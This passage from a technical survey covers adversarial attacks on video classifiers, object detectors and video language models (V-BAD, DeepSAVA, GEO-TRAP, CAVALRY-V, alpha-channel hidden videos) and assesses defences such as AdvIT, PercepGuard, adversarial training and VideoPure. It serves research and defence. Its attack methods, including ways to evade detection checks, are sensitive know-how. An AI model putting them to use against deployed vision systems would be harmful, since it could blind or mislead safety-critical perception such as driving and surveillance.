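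The error can fade, as in one video with eight altered frames where the model returned to the correct label for the last four. How long it lasts also depends on the model's type of memory. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, can hold information for longer than a simple recurrent network. With the first 20 frames altered, Wei and colleagues fooled both of them every time and the simple network 95.2 percent of the time. They fooled a model that only averages its features over the frames 87.3 percent of the time, because the 20 clean frames still count in full in the average. Perturbations computed on the recurrent models fooled this averaging model in 67 to 77 percent of cases.

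Changing fewer frames also saves time. One round of the optimiser took 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

Xingxing Wei, the first author, also led a 2019 paper on attacking object detection in images and video, so "Wei et al. 2019" can mean either paper.

### Choosing the frame and bending it

I3D has no recurrent memory and applies filters across neighbouring frames, so an error in the first frame does not automatically spread to the rest of the clip. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) ran the attack of Wei and colleagues on I3D. When they altered only the first frame, the attack succeeded on 10.1 percent of UCF-101 videos. Their own method, DeepSAVA, also altered one frame and succeeded on 99.9 percent.

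Besides changing pixel values, DeepSAVA moves pixels slightly, which bends the picture as if the camera had shaken for a moment, and searches for the frame where an attack works best. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next frame to try based on the results from earlier ones. It reached the same fooling rate as trying all 40 frames, but took about 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

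| Change to a single frame | I3D | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, first frame | 10.1% | 52.8% |
| Bending, first frame | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| Both, first frame | 47.6% | 56.2% |
| Both, best frame | 99.9% | 57.2% |

The choice of frame mattered a lot for I3D but hardly at all for the recurrent model. Mu and colleagues found that the search usually picked early frames for the recurrent model, which fits the idea that errors carry forward through its memory. They did not test pixel changes alone on the best frame, so it is unclear how much I3D's near-total failure depends on the bending.

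The gap between 10 and 99.9 percent also exaggerates the difference between the methods, because each had only 100 rounds of optimisation. In another test, Mu and colleagues allowed 500 rounds and limited both methods to the same size of change, measured by the older attack's norm. The older attack then fooled I3D on 42 percent of videos, while DeepSAVA fooled it on 94 percent.

An attacker usually has to compress the altered frames back into a video file, and Mu and colleagues found that bending survives compression better than pixel changes do. They also tested whether videos made to fool one model would fool another. Between I3D and the LSTM model, videos with seven altered frames succeeded 55 percent of the time in one direction and 10 percent in the other, but the paper's text and results table contradict each other on which rate belongs to which direction.

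An object detector gives a separate output for every frame, so to keep a person hidden throughout a clip, the attacker has to alter every frame in which the person appears. Jacob and colleagues do this by adding the same pattern to every frame of a recording. They fit the pattern to that recording by averaging the detector's gradient over all its frames.

Their objective lowers the confidence of the detector's boxes and penalises the perturbation's nuclear norm. Any grid of numbers can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of values by a row of values. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of these patterns. Penalising it leaves most of the patterns at zero, just as penalising the sum of frame lengths leaves most frames unchanged. The resulting perturbation is smooth and regular, and lies mainly in the background. When Jacob and colleagues instead penalised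 the sum of all pixel changes, flickering specks followed the moving objects. They report that the new perturbation removed boxes more effectively than two earlier attacks with similar constraints and took less time to compute. Computing it requires the weights of the detector, Mask R-CNN.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker without the model's weights has to learn from its outputs. Jiang and colleagues were the first to do this for video, with a method called V-BAD. A clip of 32 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, contains 4,816,896 numbers, so testing each one separately would take millions of queries per step.

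V-BAD repeats these five steps:

1. It passes each frame through three public image classifiers, whose gradients the attacker can compute. From these it makes a draft, which gives every value in the clip a direction, +1 or −1. For an untargeted attack, the draft is meant to make the frame's features resemble those of random noise. For a targeted attack, it is meant to make them resemble the features of a frame from a video with the chosen label.
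2. It divides each frame into 8 by 8 patches. A patch covers 28 by 28 pixels and contains 2,352 values.
3. It estimates one weight per patch from pairs of score queries. For each pair, a program draws a random number for every patch and multiplies the drafts by these numbers to make the pattern that it adds to one copy of the clip and subtracts from the other. V-BAD uses 24 pairs, or 48 queries, for each estimate.
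4. It multiplies every patch of the draft by its estimated weight.
5. It changes each value in the clip by one small step in the resulting direction and cuts off any change that exceeds the cap, which is 5 percent of the brightness range, or about 13 out of 255.

With 64 patches in each of 32 frames, the attacker estimates 2,048 weights instead of 4.8 million slopes. The basic formula for step 5 uses only the sign of each number, so a positive weight keeps the draft for that patch and a negative one reverses it.

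A targeted attack is harder to start because the attacker sees a probability only for the model's top answer, which is not yet the chosen label. Jiang and colleagues begin with a different video, one that the model already gives the chosen label. They gradually change it to resemble the original, rejecting any step that loses the label, until no pixel differs from the original by more than the cap.

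The test of V-BAD used one video from each of the 101 activities in UCF-101, with a limit of 300,000 queries per video. The table compares V-BAD with a version that estimates the gradient for individual pixels and does not use image classifiers.

| Target model | Attack | V-BAD: queries | V-BAD: success | Single pixels: queries | Single pixels: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Targeted | 60,687 | 98.0% | 104,986 | 96.0% |
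| I3D | Untargeted | 3,642 | 100% | 11,571 | 98.0% |
| Recurrent model | Targeted | 84,294 | 93.1% | 159,723 | 60.4% |
| Recurrent model | Untargeted | 784 | 100% | 12,628 | 100% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they understate the number of queries needed where many attacks failed. If a service answered ten queries a second, the average targeted attack on I3D would take an hour and 41 minutes, and the average untargeted attack about six minutes.

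Untargeted attacks fooled the recurrent model especially easily, probably because it processes each frame with an image network similar to those used to draft the perturbations.

### Why a very rough estimate is enough

Jiang and colleagues found that V-BAD succeeds almost every time even though its gradient estimates point in a very different direction from the true gradient. The average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.0047, which corresponds to an angle of 89.7 degrees, nearly a right angle.

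In a space with 4.8 million dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between a random direction and the true gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4,816,896, or 0.0005, and is negative half the time. The cosine for V-BAD's estimate is about ten times larger and is positive on average.

The length of the step also helps. If V-BAD changes every value by a small amount a, the step has length a · √4,816,896, or about 2,195a. Multiplying by 0.0047 gives roughly 10a, so the attacker progresses as far as with a step of that length exactly along the gradient. The rest of the step changes many pixels but has little effect on the model's score as long as the step is small. An average untargeted attack on I3D takes about 76 such steps.

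Reducing the number of weights does not improve the estimate by itself. If the drafts were unrelated to the true gradient, 24 random pairs would give a cosine of about √(24/4,816,896), or 0.002, whether there were 2,048 patches or a million. For the single-pixel version, which uses 48 pairs, the same formula gives 0.0032, close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured. V-BAD's 0.0047 is more than twice the 0.002 expected from unrelated drafts, so its drafts must contain useful information about which neighbouring pixels should change together.

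An experiment on 20 of the activities supports this. A successful targeted attack took 49,797 queries on average with drafts from the image classifiers and 107,499 with random drafts. With the classifiers' drafts, dividing the values into random groups instead of square patches raised the average to 77,881, because it broke up the local patterns in the drafts.

It does little harm if the drafts point the wrong way, because a negative weight reverses a patch. Before any correction, their average cosine with the true gradient was −0.0003, which Jiang and colleagues found surprising.

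### Using fewer queries

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of queries by restricting the search further. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) changed only the most important frames, and within them only the regions that stand out most, usually the people and objects in the foreground.

The attack starts from a second video that the model already labels differently from the original. The difference between the two videos gives a first direction in which to change the original, and the program measures how far it has to go in this direction before the label changes. It then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. To rank the frames, the program removes the change from one frame at a time. If the model still gives the wrong label with high confidence, the change to that frame was not needed.

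The table shows the median number of queries on UCF-101. The first column gives the results for an existing still-image attack that the researchers extended to video.

| Target model | Attack | All frames | Selected frames | Selected frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Untargeted | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| C3D | Targeted | 207,945 | 313,229 | 167,217 |
| Recurrent model | Untargeted | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
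| Recurrent model | Targeted | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 |

Selecting regions accounted for most of the reduction in queries. Selecting frames reduced queries by only 9 percent in the untargeted attack on C3D and increased them in the other three cases, partly because the selection itself takes queries (about 40 percent of the total in targeted attacks). The full method needed 28 percent fewer queries than the original attack for the untargeted case on C3D and 20 percent fewer for the targeted case.

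These counts are not directly comparable with those of V-BAD. This attack always finds some change that gives the wrong label, so its success rate is 100 percent by design, and the relevant measure is the size of the change. In the targeted attack on C3D, selecting frames and regions reduced the number of queries but increased the average change from 9.1 to 10.9 out of 255.

Shasha Li, who had earlier led the work on live video classifiers, presented GEO-TRAP with Aich and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (2021). GEO-TRAP alters every frame, but the changes are related from frame to frame. The program draws random noise for a single frame, then shifts, turns, stretches or slants it by random amounts to make the noise for each frame of the clip. It queries the classifier twice, once on each side of its current estimate along the direction set by this noise,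 and corrects the estimate according to the difference between the results.

Six numbers per frame can describe any combination of shift, turn and stretch. For the 32-frame clip above, the attacker would draw 150,528 values for one frame and 192 for the movements, instead of 4.8 million. As with V-BAD, drawing fewer values helps only if the true gradient has a similar structure. That is plausible for video, because a moving hand looks much the same from one frame to the next, apart from its position and size. The researchers found that their estimates were closer to the true gradient than those of the other methods they tested.

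On Jester, the hand-gesture dataset, GEO-TRAP needed about 73.6 percent fewer queries for targeted attacks than the best earlier method and had a slightly higher success rate. A reduction of this size would cut 60,000 queries to about 16,000. The earlier method also used movement, but took it from the clean video instead of searching for it.

### Video language models and attacks without queries

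An attacker can avoid queries altogether by using a surrogate model. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this against video language models, using the small open model InternVL-2.5-1B as the surrogate. It trained a generator, a network that receives a frame and outputs a perturbation that changes no value by more than 16 out of 255.

The generator learns to maximise:

0.1 · A + 20 · V + 10 · R

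A is high when the surrogate gives a low probability to the words of the correct answer. V measures how far the perturbation moves the features that the surrogate extracts from the picture. R measures the same thing in a second image network trained to resist attacks. Such networks respond more smoothly to small changes, which Zhang and colleagues expected to help the perturbation transfer.

Training started with captioned photographs and one fixed question, which asked the model to describe the picture. It continued with varied questions about photographs and ended with video. In the video stage, the frames in each batch came from the same video and shared one question, which encouraged the generator to produce similar perturbations for neighbouring frames.

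The researchers tested seven other models on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos of 30 seconds to 6 minutes, and a language model scored the answers. The table gives the scores for five of the models. A lower score means a stronger attack. The last column shows the results for X-Transfer, an earlier universal perturbation that is the same in every frame and every video.

| Model | No attack | CAVALRY-V | X-Transfer |
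|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.52 |

Scores fell by 6 to 14 percent across all seven models, so most answers were probably about as good as before. The paper's main figure, an average improvement of 22.8 percent, is relative to the drop caused by the next best attack. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the score dropped by 0.18, compared with 0.17 under the next best attack. The main comparison leaves out random noise of the same strength, which might also lower the scores a little.

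A perturbation fitted to each frame was therefore only slightly better than a constant one. One reason may be that the models can answer some questions without the picture. In one of the paper's examples, the attack made a model identify a Mercedes as a Fiat, but the model still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is.

CAVALRY-V also depends less on recorded video than the other attacks in this group, because its generator handles each frame separately and needs no future frames. Zhang and colleagues report that it perturbs a several-minute video within seconds. It could probably run on a live feed with a short delay, though they tested it only on stored videos.

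### A second video in the transparency channel

Some video formats store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This number, called alpha, says how opaque the pixel is. A player uses it to blend the picture with a background:

displayed value = α · C + (1 − α) · B

C is the stored colour, B is the background, and α ranges from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). Many models accept only three colour channels, so the software that prepares their input discards α and passes on C.

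*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this mismatch to put two videos into one file. On a black background, B is 0 and the player displays α · C. The attacker stores the video meant for the model as C and sets α to the value for human viewers divided by the value for the model. The player therefore shows people the video meant for them, while the model receives C.

Alpha cannot be greater than 1, so the video for people must be darker than the video for the model at every pixel. Yi and colleagues scaled the video for people to brightness values between 0 and 0.4 and the video for the model to values between 0.4 and 1. If a pixel should be 0.2 for people and 0.7 for the model, the attacker stores 0.7 with an alpha of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and a player with a black background displays 0.2. A player with a mid-grey background of 0.5 would display 0.56, and the video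 for the model could become visible. Yi and colleagues found black backgrounds in VLC and QuickTime, but grey ones in the YouTube and Google Drive players.

They combined 20 driving videos into ten pairs and ran five object detectors on the results. In every case, the detected boxes matched the hidden video best, with an average similarity of 44 percent to the hidden video and 8 percent to the visible one. They also made 6,660 combined videos from UCF-101 to test Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to written labels. According to the results table, its first choice was the hidden video's label in 71.6 percent of cases. The text gives more than 90 percent, but that is the figure for the top five labels. In three examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden scene.

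The attack depends entirely on how the software decodes transparency. It needs no queries, surrogate or optimiser, and it does not exploit a weakness of the model, since the detectors correctly reported what was in the video they received. Converting a video to MP4, which does not store transparency, removes the mismatch between what the viewer and the model see. Software can also blend each frame with a black background before passing it to the model, as Yi and colleagues suggest, so that the model receives the same picture as the viewer. The method also limits how the videos can look, because both must be in black and white and the one for people is dark.

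### Why thousands of queries do not fit a live feed

A 32-frame clip at 25 frames a second lasts 1.28 seconds. To compute a V-BAD perturbation while the clip is being filmed, an attacker would have to query the model more than 2,800 times a second for an untargeted attack and about 47,000 times a second for a targeted one.

Faster answers to the attacker's queries would not solve the problem, because the first frame goes to the classifier more than a second before the camera records the last one, and the attacker cannot alter a frame that has already been sent. Delaying the feed would help only if the attacker could finish every query before the next clip was due.

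The queries also have to use the same clip. V-BAD compares two answers that differ only because of a small change to the pixels. With successive moments of a live feed, the scene would change between queries too. A person turning their head might change the probability by 0.1, while the test pattern changes it by 0.001, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the pattern from the difference between the answers.

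An attacker could record the camera's feed for a day and run the queries on that recording, using another copy of the same product. The resulting perturbation would be computed for the recorded video, so it would be useful on the live feed only if it also worked on new frames. Universal perturbations address this problem.

White-box attacks need no queries, but many are still too slow for a live feed. DeepSAVA's search alone takes 16 seconds for a 40-frame video. The attack by Wei and colleagues is faster when it changes only one frame, but they changed the first frame of the video, and an attacker on a live feed can't tell where each clip begins.

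### Computing perturbations in real time

A few researchers have tried to compute perturbations fast enough to fit in the time between frames. In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) split the computation into a slow part before the attack and a fast part during it. They noticed that the perturbations resemble each other when an attacker makes a model misclassify many pictures of one class as the same wrong class.

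In the slow part, a program attacks a set of sample pictures of one class, for example stop signs that should be misclassified as speed limit signs. It compares the resulting perturbations in pairs and keeps the one that correlates most strongly with the rest. When a new picture arrives, the optimiser starts from this perturbation instead of from zero, so it needs fewer rounds to adapt it.

On ImageNet photographs, one round of optimisation reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55.6 percent when starting from the prepared pattern, compared with 71.9 percent from a random start and 75 percent from zero. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 0 percent with all three, so the prepared pattern saves time but does not make the final attack stronger. At a success rate of 60 percent, the method processed 16 pictures a second, while the ordinary attack took 1.6 seconds per picture. On smaller pictures of 32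 by 32 pixels, the method reached the same success rate at 200 pictures a second.

Sixteen pictures a second is about half the frame rate of an ordinary camera, but Guesmi and colleagues used an old graphics processor, and a newer one would be faster. A more serious limit is that the attacker needs the model's weights and has to know in advance what kind of object will appear. The researchers also tested the attack on separate still pictures and counted any wrong label as a success, although the attack aimed for a particular one.

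Object detectors are easier to attack in real time because they handle one frame at a time. *Adversarial Detection* (2022) describes a system that makes the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 detect objects that aren't there. The attacker draws a rectangle over the camera feed on a web page, and the system computes a faint perturbation inside the rectangle that raises the detector's confidence in an object there. The system needs the detector's weights and access to the digital frames.

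One round of the calculation took 41 milliseconds on a graphics processor. For still pictures, the attack needed an average of 7.5 rounds (306 milliseconds) to create one false box with a perturbation of 64 by 64 pixels, and 4.4 rounds (180 milliseconds) with one of 128 by 128 pixels. Perturbations smaller than 16 by 16 pixels did not work.

Even one round is slightly too slow for video at 30 frames a second. But instead of starting again for each frame, the system can improve the previous perturbation by another round, as Wu and colleagues later did to flood trackers with false boxes. If the scene hardly changes, the false object would appear after about a third of a second and remain.

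The researchers connected the system to a simulated robot and a small real one, and they report that it ran at close to real time in a demonstration on an ordinary laptop processor. However, they measured success rates only on 5,823 still pictures. On moving video, the perturbation would always be at least one round behind the scene, and this delay would matter more if the camera moved fast.

Reusing a perturbation in this way is harder against an action recogniser. Its output depends on the whole clip, and by the time the attacker can compute a gradient for frame 16, the recogniser has already received the first 15 frames. The attacker can change only later frames, without knowing what they will contain. Guesmi and colleagues mention an earlier attack on streaming data that was designed for this situation. Its designers first ran a slow attack on complete recordings, then trained a network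 to imitate the results using only the input that had already arrived.

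## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can look for contradictions between frames, search the feed for the perturbation, retrain the model, clean each video before it reaches the model, or protect the camera and its link. How well these defences perform in tests depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation against the model and the defence together.

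Temporal Shuffle puts the frames of a clip in random order before the model processes them. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. An action recogniser correctly labelled 84.1 percent of the altered UCF-101 videos when the attacker ignored the shuffling, but only 12.9 percent when the attacker accounted for it.

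### Comparing neighbouring frames

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, used optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames. Their check has four steps:

1. It estimates the flow from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. It moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, which gives a prediction of the current frame.
3. It runs the model on both the predicted frame and the real one.
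4. It raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

A perturbation computed for a single frame works only if it lines up with that frame's pixels. The earlier frame contains a different perturbation or none, and moving its pixels breaks the alignment, so the model gives different outputs for the two pictures. The check therefore catches errors that come and go. In tests on several tasks, including object detection and action recognition, it found more than 95 percent of altered frames and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Only the lower end of that range is fast enough to check every frame of ordinary video.

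Stronger perturbations were somewhat harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues report the probability that the check rates a random altered frame as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing would give 50 percent. For object detectors, this probability fell from 98.3 percent with a perturbation cap of 2 out of 255 to 83.5 percent with a cap of 32. With the cap at 32, comparing five earlier frames instead of one raised it to 95.2 percent. For object detectors, the check compares only the positions of boxes, so it might miss an attack that changes a label but leaves the box in place.

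The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, who tried to fool the model on both the real and the predicted frame, and the detection rate hardly changed. But this attacker optimised only the current frame, which affects the prediction only through the estimated motion. The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adds the same perturbation to every frame, which alters the earlier frame too.

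Suppose a fixed camera films a wall with a pixel value of 120, and the attacker adds 6 to that pixel in every frame. Because the wall does not move, the check correctly predicts 126. The model makes the same error on the predicted and real frames, so there is no contradiction to detect. Where an object moves, the prediction moves the perturbation with it, while in the real frame the perturbation stays in place. With a shift of five pixels, the resulting mismatch is large if the perturbation is a fine pattern and small if it is a smooth one.

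Xie and colleagues tested this check on their smooth procedural noise. The check detected the noise in only 10 to 22 percent of cases and raised false alarms on 2 to 5 percent of clean videos. By the probability measure, it scored 54 to 65 percent against this noise, little better than guessing, but at least 97 percent against three other attacks. One of these was the universal perturbation of Shasha Li and colleagues, which is prepared in advance, so advance preparation alone is not enough to evade the check. Li's team made both a 16-frame and a single-image version, and Xie and colleagues do not distinguish between them in their comparison, so it is unclear how often the check misses a constant image.

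Another defence uses motion to repair the video. Perturbations distort the estimated optical flow, so the method in *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) searches for a counter-perturbation that makes neighbouring frames consistent again. This raised accuracy by up to 72 percentage points against ordinary attacks, but the reported gain against an adaptive attacker was only a little over 7 points.

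### Checking a label against movement

Even if an object has the same wrong label in every frame, that label may not match how the object moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a defence that checks for this mismatch. A recurrent network classifies each tracked object using only the position, height and width of its box in successive frames, and the system raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. For example, a car labelled as a person in every frame still has a wide box and moves like a car. About five frames are enough for a decision.

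The researchers placed adversarial patches on cars in real driving footage to make YOLOv3 label them as people. The adaptive attacker also tried to make the bounding boxes resemble a person's, for instance by making them tall and narrow. The last column gives the share of all cars that YOLOv3 mislabelled without an alarm.

| Patch size, in a 416 × 416 picture | Wrong labels caught, attacker unaware | Wrong labels caught, adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
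|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

A second version of PercepGuard also receives the speed of the car carrying the camera and the object's relative speed. A person does not travel just ahead of a car at motorway speed, so this information can reveal a false label whatever the shape of the box. This version caught 99.4 percent of adaptive attacks with the largest patch, but the result is not directly comparable with the earlier 85.7 percent because the second test used simulated driving. Detection fell to 85.3 percent when the attacker also falsified the speed sensor, and to 72.7 percent when they falsified the lidar as well. In physical tests with a monitor or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

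PercepGuard also raised false alarms for about 5 percent of ordinary objects in the real footage. A car that passes 100 objects would get about five false alarms, too many to brake for each one. PercepGuard can only check objects that the detector has found, so it has nothing to examine when a pattern hides a pedestrian from the detector.

Later systems also defend against wrong labels, including *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues), which combines several kinds of reasoning about an object. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks on its system need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. That would rule out most faint digital perturbations, but printed patterns are already strong.

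### Averaging frames to find a fixed signal

A constant perturbation stays at the same pixels while the scene changes, so averaging many frames can reveal it.

Suppose a pixel's value varies with a standard deviation of 40 as the scene changes. The average of n independent frames then has an uncertainty of 40/√n. With 64 frames the uncertainty is 5, so an offset of 10 is twice the uncertainty. This suggests a perturbation but doesn't prove one, because about 1,700 of the 37,632 colour values in a 112 by 112 pixel frame would differ from their true average by at least that much by chance. With 1,600 frames the uncertainty falls to 1, and an offset of 10 is unmistakable.

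The frames have to be independent. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so 64 in a row provide little more information than one. A defender who samples a frame every five seconds needs just over five minutes for 64 frames and about two and a quarter hours for 1,600.

Averaging frames to find a constant perturbation also requires the scene to move. If the camera is fixed on a still scene, a wall with a pixel value of 120 and an offset of 10 looks the same as a wall with a value of 130, however many frames the defender averages. The defender then needs a clean average from the same camera in similar light for comparison. A defender with a camera on a car may not need one, because the average of thousands of different road scenes should be smooth. Fine-grained patterns would stand out against it, but so would dirt, faulty pixels and a printed time stamp. Smooth noise could pass for ordinary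 shading.

The same method could find a sticker on the lens. For example, a pixel that normally averages 120 would average 99 at the centre of the blob used to illustrate the blending formula.

An attacker who expects this check can vary the signal. If the perturbation repeats every 16 frames, the defender can average every sixteenth frame, but this requires 16 times as much video. Switching at random between ten unrelated perturbations is harder to counter, because their average is only about a third as strong as each one.

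Published detectors of universal perturbations learn what such patterns look like. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) placed a second network in front of an image classifier. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the second network on clean and perturbed images to produce a version that the classifier would label like the clean original. A separate detector examines the difference between the network's input and output. If it finds a perturbation, the classifier receives the cleaned image. Otherwise, it receives the unmodified input.

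The cleaning network works on a single picture, so it needs neither a moving scene nor a clean reference. Akhtar and colleagues report success rates of up to 97.5 percent on new pictures with perturbations that the network had not seen in training. However, they acknowledge that an attacker who obtains the network can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. They recommend keeping the network secret, and they expect that the stronger perturbations needed to beat it will be easier to detect.

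Xie and colleagues trained detectors specifically to find their procedural noise in video. The detectors caught only 44 to 57 percent of the perturbed videos, raised false alarms on 4 to 8 percent of clean ones, and were too slow for a live feed. The team also proposed comparing the current frame with the unchanging background of a surveillance picture, which, like averaging, would require a clean reference.

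### Training on perturbed video

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. In each round, a program computes perturbations against the current model and then adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the perturbed videos correctly:

minimise over weights θ:  the average of [max over allowed δ of J(F(x + δ), y)]

J measures the error of the model F on a video x with the correct label y. The inner maximisation is an attack that takes many gradient steps, so training is slow.

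*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the inner attack to a single step. To make up for the weaker attack, the method separates each video into coarse shapes and fine detail, then shifts the fine detail by several frames so the model learns to rely on it less. It also trains the model to give consistent answers to weakly and strongly disturbed versions of the same video.

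The trained models were tested with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks that adapts to this kind of defence by using the defended model's own gradients. The table gives the models' accuracy on UCF-101, with pixel changes capped at 10 out of 255.

| Model | Training | Clean videos | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | – |
| 3D ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 42.5% | 30.4% | 102 min |
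| 3D ResNet-18 | Faster method | 44.5% | 35.7% | 40 min |
| Video Swin | Ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | – |
| Video Swin | Standard adversarial | 40.2% | 27.1% | 372 min |
| Video Swin | Faster method | 61.7% | 46.2% | 115 min |

Standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9 points for one model and 20 for the other. The faster method lowered it by 7 points for the first model and did not lower it for the second. Even in the best result, the model mislabels more than half of the attacked videos, and all these models started with much lower accuracy than the C3D model in the universal attacks, which had 91.8 percent. The paper's PGD results are less convincing because in several cases the models did better under that attack than on clean videos, which suggests that the attack was weak or that the two figures are not comparable.

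The trade-off also appears in surveillance. *FrameShield* (2025), a system for detecting unusual events in video, lost clean accuracy under adversarial training. A training objective designed to balance clean accuracy and robustness recovered a little of the lost accuracy but made the system clearly less robust.

Universal perturbations need a separate test because a model trained on perturbations made for single videos may still be vulnerable to them. Xie and colleagues trained some models on generic universal perturbations and others on their own procedural noise. The last two columns give the success rate of each type of noise.

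| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Perlin noise | Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Ordinary | 86.2% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| C3D | General universal perturbations | 78.5% | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| C3D | The attack's own noise | 77.2% | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| I3D | Ordinary | 88.7% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| I3D | General universal perturbations | 80.4% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| I3D | The attack's own noise | 78.6% | 50.3% | 47.4% |

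Here the defender adapted to the attacker. A real defender would rarely know the noise formula, so the middle row for each model is more realistic. In those rows, the attack still succeeded about two thirds of the time.

### Cleaning the video before the model reads it

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the input and leaves the model unchanged. VideoPure does this with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic video. It compresses the clip into a smaller representation, adds a little noise to obscure fine structure and reconstructs the video with the diffusion model. It uses the noise pattern predicted for the first frame in every frame, which helps preserve the motion. During reconstruction, it pushes each frame away from its perturbed version while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. The action recogniser then labels seven intermediate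 versions of the video, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Jiang and colleagues compared VideoPure with other purifiers on UCF-101. The table gives one action recogniser's accuracy on videos that it labelled correctly without any attack or defence. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks tested, adaptive or not.

| Defence | Clean videos | PGD, defence ignored | PGD, adapted | Most effective attack |
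|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Temporal Shuffle | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure, an older diffusion method | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% |

The adapted attack did worse against VideoPure than the attack that did not account for the defence, although extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker, who can always go back to the simpler method. The adapted attack probably could not follow the gradient. Computing a gradient through the whole diffusion process takes a great deal of memory, so this attack estimates it by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. VideoPure is deliberately designed to make the gradient hard to follow, and a better estimate might lower its measured robustness.

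VideoPure's average result in the paper was 85.9 percent, but its lowest results across two models and two datasets were between 55 and 66 percent. The lowest results matter more because an attacker would choose the attack that works best. The perturbations in these tests changed pixel values by at most 4 out of 255, less than half the cap in the universal attack of Li and colleagues.

Diffusion is also slow. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, found that classifying a video took 43 to 74 times as long with DiffPure, compared with 1.7 to 4.4 times as long with their own method, SECVID. SECVID uses a network to convert the video into a list of values that are mostly zero. A clustering step then removes small differences by replacing groups of values with the nearest of a fixed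 set, and a second network reconstructs the video.

SECVID improved accuracy over earlier defences by 38.5 to 866.2 percent in tests that included GEO-TRAP and procedural noise. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 5 to 48 percent accuracy would count as 860 percent. Song and colleagues also tested patches designed to disrupt the conversion step and report that the defence withstood them. They list a loss of accuracy on clean video as one of its drawbacks.

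### Masking patches and proving a limit

Because a patch confines the attack to one region, a defender can try to find that region and cover it. Software can look for sharp edges and unusually dense detail, or a network can learn to outline patches. The system then fills the area with grey. An attacker who knows this can design a smoother patch, much as the makers of the AdvSerial clothing matched its seams. After a false alarm, the mask might also cover a real road sign.

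A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the output, whatever the patch's design. One kind of proof relies on a majority vote. Suppose a picture 224 pixels wide is cut into overlapping vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and the last ones wrapping round the edge. A classifier labels each strip separately, and the most common label wins. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. If 170 strips are labelled "stop sign" and 40 have the next most common label, an attacker who switches 51 labels from the first to the second still leaves "stop sign" ahead by 119 to 91. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so no adaptive test is necessary.

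The proof covers only patches of the assumed size in pixels. A sticker 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres, where it touches 83 strips, enough to overturn the vote. Even for patches of the assumed size, the proof shows only that the label cannot change. The label can still be wrong, and a classifier that uses narrow strips will make more mistakes on clean pictures.

Motion in a clip weakens the guarantee. If each strip runs through all the frames, a patch fixed to one part of the picture still touches 51 strips, but a patch on a person who moves 60 pixels across the picture can touch 111. Perturbations that cover the whole frame, such as flicker or a constant digital signal, touch every strip, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

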